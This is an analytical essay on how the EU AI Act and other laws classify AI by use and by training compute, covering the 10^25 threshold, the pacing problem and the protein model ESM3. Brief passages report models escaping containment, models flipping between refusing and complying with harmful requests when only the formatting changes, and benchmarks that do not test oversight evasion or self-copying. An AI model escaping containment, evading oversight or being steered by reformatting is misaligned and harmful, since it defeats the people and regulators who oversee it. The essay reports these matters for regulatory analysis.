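# Classifying AI by use while general-purpose capabilities change: how risk categories in law hold up and how they are updated

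## Why laws sort AI by use, and how changing capabilities can defeat the sorting

Risk-based AI regulation attaches heavier duties to AI systems that could do more harm. Legislators have to estimate that harm in advance, and most base their estimates on how a system is used. Their laws closely regulate software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police, and barely regulate software that recommends songs. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is the best-known law of this kind. Colorado passed a narrower one the same year, and South Korea has its own. A similar Canadian bill never became law. US regulators have sorted medical devices by intended use for about fifty years.

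Sorting AI by use suits systems that do one job. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many jobs competently, and other firms can build it into products its maker never thought of. Its abilities can also change a great deal between when a parliament votes on a law and when a regulator first enforces it.

### One model, two legal positions

A small model might do nothing except rank text. Given a query and a set of short texts, it scores how well each text matches the query and returns the texts in order. A photo app could use it to find "children on a beach" among the captions of a family's holiday pictures, and a recruitment firm could use it to find "payroll accountant, ten years' experience" among four hundred CVs. Both products would use the same model with the same weights.

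Under the AI Act, the photo app has no mandatory duties. The recruitment product is high-risk because EU legislators listed sorting job applicants as a high-risk use. Its maker must manage its risks, document how it works, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. Those duties apply from 2 December 2027.

The two products fall into different use-case tiers, which group systems by what people use them for, regardless of technique or capability. Under the AI Act, most duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, here the employer. The tier usually depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

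The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, draws the tiers as a pyramid with four levels.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Harm that legislators judged excessive | Inferring employees' emotions at work | A ban, with narrow exceptions |
| High risk | A listed use, or a safety role in a product that EU safety law already covers | Sorting job applicants | Duties before and after sale |
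| Transparency risk, often "limited risk" | A chance that people mistake a machine, or its output, for the human kind | A customer-service chatbot | Disclosure |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | Sorting holiday photos | No mandatory duties |

Scholars disagree about whether the EU AI Act has four risk levels. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts three, leaving out limited risk because legal writers dispute that it is a separate level. Their objection has some merit, since disclosure duties and high-risk duties can both apply to a recruitment chatbot. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it classifies by capability.

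### Why legislators chose use

The most intuitive reason to sort AI by use is that the harm software does depends on what it is used for. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how the risks of general-purpose models vary. Writing children's stories risks unsuitable material, drafting legal documents risks invented content and leaked client confidences, and writing code risks security holes. A rule addressed to the model itself would have to ignore these differences and rely on technical properties such as size and computing power, which are easy to measure but correspond to no particular harm.

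Sorting by use seemed even more sensible when AI tools were built for specific tasks. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening work differently, but all help someone make decisions about people. They therefore raise much the same questions about fairness and explanation, and one set of duties could cover them all. Regulators could also build on existing rules for employment, credit and housing.

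Sorting by use is also meant to keep regulation proportionate. Gasiola and colleagues describe the AI Act's sorting as two decisions. Legislators first weigh the harm a use could do against the purpose it serves, then ask whether the reduction in risk is worth what regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. For the photo app, it plainly is not. The ban on reading employees' emotions shows how purpose affects the first decision. It makes an exception for medical or safety reasons, so a system used for those reasons is high-risk rather than prohibited, even if the software is the same.

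The last reason is precedent. Risk entered EU law through rules on environmental, health and safety hazards, and one of the two routes into the AI Act's high-risk tier still runs through product-safety legislation. In that tradition, a manufacturer declares what a product is for, and someone checks that it is safe for that purpose. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give aviation as the best example of this method. Engineers decide how critical each of an aircraft's functions is and set a maximum failure rate to match, which for flight control is one failure in a billion hours. They can set such a limit only because the purpose of flight control is well understood.

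The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but doesn't say how to combine them. Suppose one system does a harm of size 1 to one person in a hundred, and another does a harm of size 1,000 to one person in a hundred thousand. If probability is multiplied by severity, they tie at 0.01. If severity comes first, as Gasiola and colleagues read the Act, the second system is clearly worse. They found no specific method of calculation in the Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which firms that calculate their own risk choose the method that puts them in a lower tier. The tiers are therefore judgments legislators made in advance about kinds of use, based on little measurement. That is defensible, but it means the tiers depend heavily on how well legislators anticipated those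 uses.

### Legislating before the facts are in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why early predictions of a technology's harms tend to be poor. When a technology is young and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify changing it (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By the time the consequences are plain, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have told it about smog or lead in petrol. Now anyone can measure the smog, but cars are hard to change because so much else has developed around them.

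Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it easily. He did not think better forecasting would help. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) objects that correctability costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy responds that ignorance comes in degrees. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars.

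Both points apply to risk categories. A tier that only a full legislative vote can change is hard to correct. An executive body can amend a list more easily, but a firm complying with this year's list then cannot be sure what next year's will contain. Legislators also know more about some uses than others. In 2021 a legislator knew a fair amount about what hiring software did to applicants and very little about software agents that would carry out a day's work unattended, so there was no reason to expect all the categories to become outdated at the same rate.

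The tendency of law to fall behind technology is called the pacing problem, and the standard reference is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Marchant argues that lawmakers write statutes on a static view of technology, while legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. A severe example is the Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958 to ban any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought such substances were rare, but later testing suggested that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Courts refused to let agencies exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not update the law until 1996.

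AI capabilities can change substantially in much less time than the almost three and a half years between the AI Act's publication and the application of its rules for listed uses. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The same table puts two other leading models at about 21%, so legislators can't assume a single level of ability even at one point in time.

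The index measures capability, so its score does not show whether the law is failing. An agent that can finish an architect's drawing does not treat job applicants worse as a result, and a category that still fits needs no amendment however high the score climbs. Wang and colleagues add that capability tests are often only weakly linked to performance on real tasks, though this objection applies less to an index built from paid work than to a multiple-choice exam. The two figures support a narrower conclusion, that beliefs about which jobs software can do unaided may become outdated well within one legislative cycle.

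A similar caution applies to the pacing literature, where much of the evidence is growth curves for technologies such as DNA sequencing and computing power. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has been making this objection for two decades. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she argues that law and technology are not two runners at measurable points on a track, as the image of a race implies. Most inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no legal response. In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she observes that killing someone is murder whatever the device. She also borrows Oliver Wendell Holmes's old joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case over a butter churn because he could find no law about churns.

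*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it". Its reasons are that forecasts are unreliable and that early legislation leads to biased enforcement and capture of regulators by those they regulate. This is a serious argument against passing a new statute for each new threat. It is weaker once a list of risky uses is in force, because leaving an outdated list unchanged is also a choice, and firms must still comply with it.

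### Rules that last and rules that change

If technology itself makes a poor target, the usual advice is technology-neutral drafting, which defines a rule by effects or functions rather than by a particular technique. Bennett Moses tests the idea on car brakes. A rule that every vehicle must have anti-lock brakes favours one device. A better rule says that a vehicle must stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road, and lets manufacturers choose how. But a car that stops badly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits would break this rule, even though it serves the rule's purpose of saving lives. Legislators can write a more general rule about avoiding harmful collisions, but a sufficiently odd vehicle will defeat that as well. No invention can outdate the most general version, "All must act so as to preserve human life", but it is too vague to guide a manufacturer in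 designing a car.

She concludes that legislators should draft rules as generally as they can while keeping them workable, and should still expect problems. A careful drafter can prevent some of these, for example by saying whether "vehicle" includes roller skates, but no drafter can prevent them all. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so nobody writing a rule about "the mother" in 1800 had reason to ask which of two women it meant.

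Some writers think a neutral law should have no AI category at all. A commentary from AEI, a US think tank, criticizes Colorado's law on these grounds. It says that law already forbids killing whether the killer uses a hammer or "AI", and that the way to stop wrongful discrimination is to forbid discrimination. Currie, Leimeister and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that general principles are not enough for systems this opaque and autonomous. They seem to be right, at least about hiring. A rejected applicant can sue over discrimination only if she suspects it, and she may not know that software ranked her, let alone how. A duty on the provider to test and document the system beforehand applies even if she never finds out.

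Special rules have their own drawbacks, which Bennett Moses sets out in a chapter of the pacing-problem volume. They leave gaps, require the state to run several regimes side by side, and tend to fix in law a temporary state of the technology, and narrow groups can shape them to their advantage. She says the choice depends on the technology and the setting. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* suggests a middle course of asking how a given application changes people's behavior, and regulating where that change creates a reason to.

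The alternative to writing a rule that never needs changing is adaptive regulation, which is designed to be revised as evidence arrives. Revisions may follow a schedule, which McCray, Oye and Petersen call planned adaptation, or happen when an official decides it is time. Bennear and Wiener contrast this discretionary kind with the planned kind. Marchant and colleagues list several tools: sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it; compulsory periodic reviews; faster rule-making; and broad principles in place of detailed rules.

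These tools have known weaknesses. Legislators often renew an expiring law without reviewing it closely. Over the years, principles come to work like rules. One fast-track procedure lets a US agency adopt a rule without the usual round of public comment, but the agency must withdraw the rule if it receives a single adverse comment, so the procedure is useful only for uncontroversial changes.

Making only part of a law adaptable can be worse than making none of it adaptable, as Marchant's example from air pollution shows. US law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its ozone standard every five years. In 1990 Congress wrote a graduated set of penalties for places that missed the standard, but tied them to the figure then in force. When the agency revised both the figure and the way of measuring it seven years later, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation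 followed.

Bennett Moses has more confidence in delegation, where a legislature sets the goal and an expert agency writes the details, which it can update faster than a parliament could. But she notes that an agency with power over vehicle safety has no power over travel by anything else. Delegation therefore lets officials update the rules within a category but not change the boundary the legislature set. Her argument also relied partly on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024.

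### The use that somebody has to know

Use-case tiers combine ideas from both schools. They are neutral about technique, so the recruitment firm's product is high-risk whether it runs on a neural network or on a method not yet invented. They can also be adaptive if the list of uses is open to amendment. In theory, this seems a good answer to the pacing problem.

Sorting AI by use assumes that each system has a use that someone can name before the system goes on sale. *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (Kaminski, 2023) explains that policy-makers work with an imagined scene, a typical setting with typical people in it, and that social uses of technology can alter the setting until the rule no longer serves its goals. In the scene behind use-case tiers, a company builds a tool for a task, states that task, and sells the tool to a customer who uses it as stated. The stated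 use and the actual use more or less match, so nobody needs to ask which of them the law is about.

Developers of task-specific systems trained a model on examples of one task, and using it for another generally meant building another model. Wang and colleagues list three ways this helped regulators. An evaluator knew what to test, because the training objective defined the task, and knew where to stop, because the inputs were bounded. A second evaluator with the same data could also reproduce the result. A general-purpose model has none of these advantages. Its developers train it to predict missing pieces of text, and it is fitted to particular tasks later, through further training or simply through what a user types. A firm can adapt the model without knowing how it was built, and without the original developer knowing what the adaptation is for.

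Levy and Perl find the same reliance on prior knowledge in Chinese and US frameworks as in the EU's. They read all three as depending on someone being able to judge a system's risk before deployment and confirm that judgment with standard tests. They cite experiments in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time when only the formatting of the request changed. This suggests that passing a test at the time of sale is weaker evidence of safety for such a model than for a braking system, though one finding about one kind of test does not prove that prior assessment is hopeless.

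Despite these problems, Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators continue to target uses and impacts. They also recommend looking at all the people and institutions involved in a use, since the weak point is often outside the software. In their account, the harm still happens where the system is used, such as a hiring office or a bank, but the law can no longer assume that the provider knew about that use when it released the product.

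### Four kinds of mismatch

A law can be out of date in several ways, and the repair depends on which. Bennett Moses sorts cases in general into a need for special rules, uncertainty about how old rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules whose original reason no longer holds. For use-based AI categories, it is more practical to sort problems by which elements no longer match each other.

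A *missing use* is one that no category names. For example, a list that covers only hiring, lending and policing omits a companion chatbot that a lonely fifteen-year-old talks to every night. Whether or not the chatbot is harmful, the law places it in the lowest tier or, at most, requires a notice that it is a machine, until someone adds an entry for it.

A system with *no fixed purpose* will not stay in one category, even if the categories are good. An AI office assistant that its provider described as a productivity aid may write a birthday message at nine o'clock and rank job applicants at ten. Ranking applicants is already on the list, so adding entries would not help. It is unclear whether the product belongs under that entry and, if so, who should carry the duties.

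A *changed risk* arises when a listed use becomes more or less dangerous after legislators have rated it. For example, a tool might summarise CVs for a recruiter who then reads the originals. As the summaries improve, the recruiter starts to read only the summaries. The tool has the same stated purpose and makes fewer mistakes, but each mistake now decides somebody's application. Risk can also fall. An 1872 California statute conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child, which was sensible when paternity could not be tested. Legislators changed the rule to admit blood tests in 1980, decades after the tests had entered paternity suits.

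The *wrong unit* is the most awkward of the four, because the danger lies in the model itself rather than in its use. A stolen model that can break into computer networks is dangerous even if its owner was selling it as a homework helper. A New York bill has provisions against this kind of theft, but Wang and colleagues note that its drafters used a definition of AI broad enough to cover any software that makes predictions or recommendations. A list of uses can't cover this danger, however long it is or however often it is revised. The obvious remedy is to classify models as well as uses, but this brings back the objection that the things regulators can measure about a model, such as its size or the computing power used to build it, are poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues would use such proxies sparingly, though EU legislators had by then already written one into the AI Act.

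## The EU adds a second classification, for general-purpose models

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, dated 21 April 2021, classified AI systems by use alone and had no rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament briefing, national governments and the Parliament added a chapter on these models during the negotiations. The final Act therefore classifies systems by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

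The EU added the second classification because of two of the four mismatches. General-purpose models had no fixed purpose, so nobody could say which tier they belonged in. Some legislators also came to believe the most powerful models were dangerous however people used them, which would make use the wrong basis for classifying them. The drafts first reflected the gap in November 2021. Negotiators agreed on a remedy in December 2023, the new rules applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

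### From an exemption to a chapter

Under the 2021 proposal, a company that released a language model without stating a purpose would have stayed out of the high-risk tier. A recruitment firm that turned the model into a hiring tool would have had to meet all the obligations of a high-risk provider, including documenting a model it had not built and could not inspect.

Governments noticed this problem a year before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of national ministers that must agree to EU laws, circulated a draft with a new Article 52a. Putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the regulation. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose and sold it under their own name would become its provider. This kept the use-based tiers intact but gave the compliance work to a firm that knew less about the model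 than its developer did.

France chaired the Council next and took the opposite approach. Its draft of May 2022 put duties on the providers of general-purpose systems, and the Council kept the idea in the position it agreed on 6 December 2022. If customers might use such a system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet a version of the high-risk requirements that the Commission would adapt later. A provider could avoid these requirements by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

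OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, and it reportedly reached 100 million users in two months. *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* describes the trouble ChatGPT caused for a draft law that sorted systems into categories. The Council's drafts show that governments already knew about the problem, but after ChatGPT they could no longer treat it as a technicality.

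Legal scholars criticized the Council's solution within weeks. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer pointed out in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that a versatile model nearly always has at least one possible high-risk use, so almost every large model would count as high-risk. Its developer would then have to manage the risks of every listed use at once, including hiring, lending and policing. The scholars expected only the largest companies to be able to afford that. They preferred to attach the heavy duties to actual high-risk uses, while giving developers some minimum duties and requiring firms along the supply chain to cooperate.

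By contrast, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that legislators should stop trying to fit systems like ChatGPT into the high-risk list and give them their own risk category. They reasoned that these systems differ from the AI the Commission had in mind because nobody builds them for a particular context and because so many people use them for so many things.

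Parliament came close to creating a separate category. Its position of 14 June 2023 contained an Article 28b on "foundation models", meaning models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Their providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, write technical documentation and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. These duties did not depend on a model's size or capability, so they would have applied equally to a small company's model and to GPT-4.

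In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The compromise that negotiators reached on the night of 8 December gave all general-purpose models some light duties and a few models heavier ones, using training compute to decide which models got the heavier duties. Algolia's *Article 52a* is a draft of the classification rule from before the final renumbering, and it already includes the threshold of 10^25 operations. The rule is Article 51 in the published Act.

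The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the threshold of 10^25 operations was meant to capture the most advanced models. At the time, training a model at that threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies had systemic-risk models. These facts indicate who could afford to train such a model, but they don't identify any dangerous ability that appears at 10^25 operations, and nobody has shown that one does.

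### How a model gets into the upper tier

A model must first count as general-purpose, which under the Act means that it displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and is suitable for building into many kinds of product. The definition applies however a company releases the model, whether as a free download or a paid service, but it excludes models still used only for research or prototyping before release.

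The Act does not define "significant generality". Under one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, models with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on a large amount of data, should qualify. The Commission gave a more practical test in guidelines adopted on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A model is probably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather, even if they used far more computing power.

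Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks they could pose across the Union, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A model can enter this upper tier in two ways. The main one is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. Article 52 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires the Commission to reject these arguments if they are too weak.

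The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output a model handles, its abilities, and how many businesses and people use it. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. This matters for AI agents because a model that can work alone for a day may be more dangerous than its training compute suggests.

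| Question | Test | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? | More than 10^23 operations, and it generates language | An indicator in non-binding guidelines |
| Does it pose systemic risk? | More than 10^25 operations | A presumption in the Act, which the provider can contest |
| Does it pose systemic risk despite falling below that line? | The Annex XIII criteria | A decision by the Commission |

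The two classifications can apply to the same product. If a recruitment firm uses a systemic-risk model to build a tool that ranks applicants, the firm has the duties of a high-risk provider and the model's developer has the duties of the upper tier. The model chapter does not answer the harder question of whether a chatbot is a high-risk system when people happen to use it to rank applicants.

### Counting the operations

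Anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text went into it can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes in training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model.

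Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had a version with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk. The smallest model in the family has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10^23 floating-point operations. This exceeds the indicator for a general-purpose model but is far below the systemic-risk threshold. Meta released both models before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to make them comply.

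The guidelines made it much harder for small models to qualify as general-purpose. By the formula, a model with one billion parameters, the size that the recital treats as general enough, would need almost 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations. Few developers would train so small a model on so much text.

The estimate covers only the main training run. Article 51 counts cumulative computation, including later rounds of training, so a model that finishes its main run at 9 × 10^24 could still cross the threshold. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need a different calculation, because counting them all would make the figure too high. None of this is difficult for developers, who know what they ran, but outsiders often have to guess because many companies no longer publish the size of their models.

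### A fixed line and a moving technology

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years bring three halvings, and an ability that once took 10^25 operations takes about 1.25 × 10^24:

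10^25 ÷ 2^(24/8) = 10^25 ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^24

The new model can do what the old one did, but its training compute is one-eighth of the threshold. The estimated halving time is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed after two years could be anywhere between about 4 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

The estimate also covers no models newer than 2023, and progress may be faster now. For illustration, if the halving time were four months, a compute requirement of 10^25 operations would fall to about 1.6 × 10^23 in two years, only slightly above the indicator for a general-purpose model of any kind.

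As computation gets cheaper and companies buy more of it, models far from the most advanced now exceed 10^25 operations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months. By December, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* was covering an American argument over the same number. Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said it was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train the leading models.

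A fixed threshold therefore starts to miss efficient models that have dangerous abilities and to catch large models that are unremarkable. Lowering it would catch more of the dangerous models but also more of the unremarkable ones, and raising it would catch fewer of both.

Which error matters more depends on the tier's purpose, and the Act is unclear about that purpose. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. By that definition, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve, and a model that was alarming in 2023 can leave the tier without becoming any safer. But the Act also describes systemic risk in terms of harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. An ability that was dangerous in 2023 is presumably still dangerous in a model a tenth of the size, unless society has since built defences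 against it.

The power to update the threshold involves the same tension. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because models gain more ability from each operation, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford to train models above it.

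### Nobody has moved it

The compute threshold ought to be one of the easiest parts of the Act to correct. Most of the Act can be changed only through full legislation, but the European Commission (2025) includes the threshold and the list of high-risk uses among the parts it can change itself. A new threshold would not need a vote of approval from Parliament or the Council, though either could object to it.

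Discussion of changing the threshold began before the rules applied. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the classification, although Article 52 already gives them a form of this. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, which might have done more to identify capable models below the threshold. In April, the Commission had still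 not committed to a new threshold.

In the official text as of 27 July 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the threshold is still 10^25. Legislators had just amended the Act, but they did not change the threshold, and they kept the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes. The Commission had announced no change by early December.

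The Commission had not announced any designation under Annex XIII either. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, has existed only since June 2026. When it met on 23 November, officials told it about their first enforcement actions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel had also contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. Neither request required a designation, because the leading companies' models are far above 10^25 and are presumed to belong to the tier. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services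 Act*.

The law allows the threshold to be updated, and nearly everyone agrees that it is out of date, but it is still the one negotiators chose in 2023. Disagreement about whether to raise or lower it probably explains part of the delay. Companies also value a stable threshold, because a training run takes months to plan and they want to know which rules will apply when it ends.

### The protein model outside the tier

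A classification by capability can leave things out, just as a list of uses can. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU's classification has left out biology. ESM3 is a family of models that works on proteins much as a language model works on text. A scientist supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for designing medicines, but it might also help somebody design a toxin or a pathogen that evades a vaccine.

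Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests, and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective, that no experiment has confirmed them, and that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. Other researchers they cite doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

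Their legal argument is stronger. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output that the Commission should consider, and a recital on systemic risk refers to lower barriers to weapons development. But Article 51 lets the Commission designate only general-purpose models, and under the guidelines a model is unlikely to be general-purpose unless it generates language. The Commission's reason is that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. ESM3 generates amino acids, and although it can do many tasks, all are in protein science. The guidelines' exclusion of models of "physical systems" seems to describe it well.

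One step in the argument does not survive a check. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anybody can download. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the guidelines' indicator, so that only the language requirement keeps it out. But they also say that its developers trained it on 771 billion tokens, and those figures do not fit together:

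6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

This is about a fifteenth of the 10^23 indicator. A model this small would have had to go through its training data about 165 times to use 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That figure is almost certainly for the largest ESM3 model, which has 98 billion parameters and would have needed only two or three passes.

The largest ESM3 model has enough compute to count as general-purpose and fails to qualify only because it does not produce language, but users can reach it only through the developer's own service, which filters requests for safety. A malicious user could copy the small model and run it privately, yet it would fail the compute indicator even if the Commission dropped the language requirement. Hayes and colleagues, who built ESM3, report in *Simulating 500 Million Years of Evolution with a Language Model* (2024) that they removed viruses and listed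 toxins from the small model's training data. This makes it less worrying than its openness suggests, though someone with suitable data might be able to restore that knowledge through further training.

A lower compute threshold for biology would not solve the problem either. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had one. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The largest ESM3 model would easily have exceeded the biological threshold, but the downloadable one would have fallen below it.

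Qureshi and colleagues discuss four remedies, and the Commission could carry out the two quickest itself. It could read "generality" broadly enough to include a model that does many tasks within one science, and then designate ESM3 under Annex XIII. It could also rewrite the guidelines, which are not binding and already call for case-by-case assessment. Qureshi and colleagues want it to do both. A broad reading would carry some legal risk, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, and a court might doubt that a model confined to proteins is "general-purpose" in any ordinary sense. It would be legally safer to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, but that takes a full legislative procedure. The fourth remedy, export controls on biological models, would do little about misuse inside the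 EU.

Bennett Moses's point about delegation applies here. The Commission can change the compute threshold within the category of general-purpose models and rewrite the criteria in Annex XIII, but it cannot extend the category to a specialised model, however dangerous.

### Why count operations at all

The best defence of compute thresholds accepts most of these criticisms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), treat compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They don't think compute alone should determine what a developer has to do about a model's risks. Compute works well as a filter because it roughly tracks general ability, a developer can measure it at almost no cost, and it is hard to disguise completely, since large training runs need large numbers of chips. Most importantly, the developer knows the figure before the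 model exists, whereas the model's capabilities can only be tested afterwards. A company has to reserve chips and budget for the run months ahead, so it can tell a regulator that a systemic-risk model is coming.

Article 51 allows the Commission to add benchmarks to the classification, but existing ones have gaps. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Among the relevant questions, on average 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% its reliability. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI unaided.

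The result partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues studied widely used question-and-answer tests but excluded coding tests, and specialist evaluators have other ways to study dangerous abilities. Still, a regulator that replaced the compute threshold with a score on a popular benchmark would mostly measure the wrong things. Specialist evaluations would be better, but they require skilled people, and the Commission has few. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement was due to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

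For a team of that size, a filter that takes almost no effort to apply is valuable, but only if it removes most of the models. In 2024, when a handful of companies were above the line, 36 people could have studied each model closely. With dozens above it, they need another way to choose which models to study, and compute no longer helps much. This is a good argument for raising the threshold, provided that the Commission also uses Annex XIII to designate smaller models with worrying abilities. If it raised the threshold without designating any, efficient but dangerous models would get even less attention.

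The filter also depends on companies reporting their training compute honestly. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But it still learns a model's training compute mainly from the company that trained it. Three civil-society groups complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on these declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They ask the EU to develop ways to check them, starting with compute use and the results of companies' own evaluations.

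## The EU's list of high-risk uses and its first annual review

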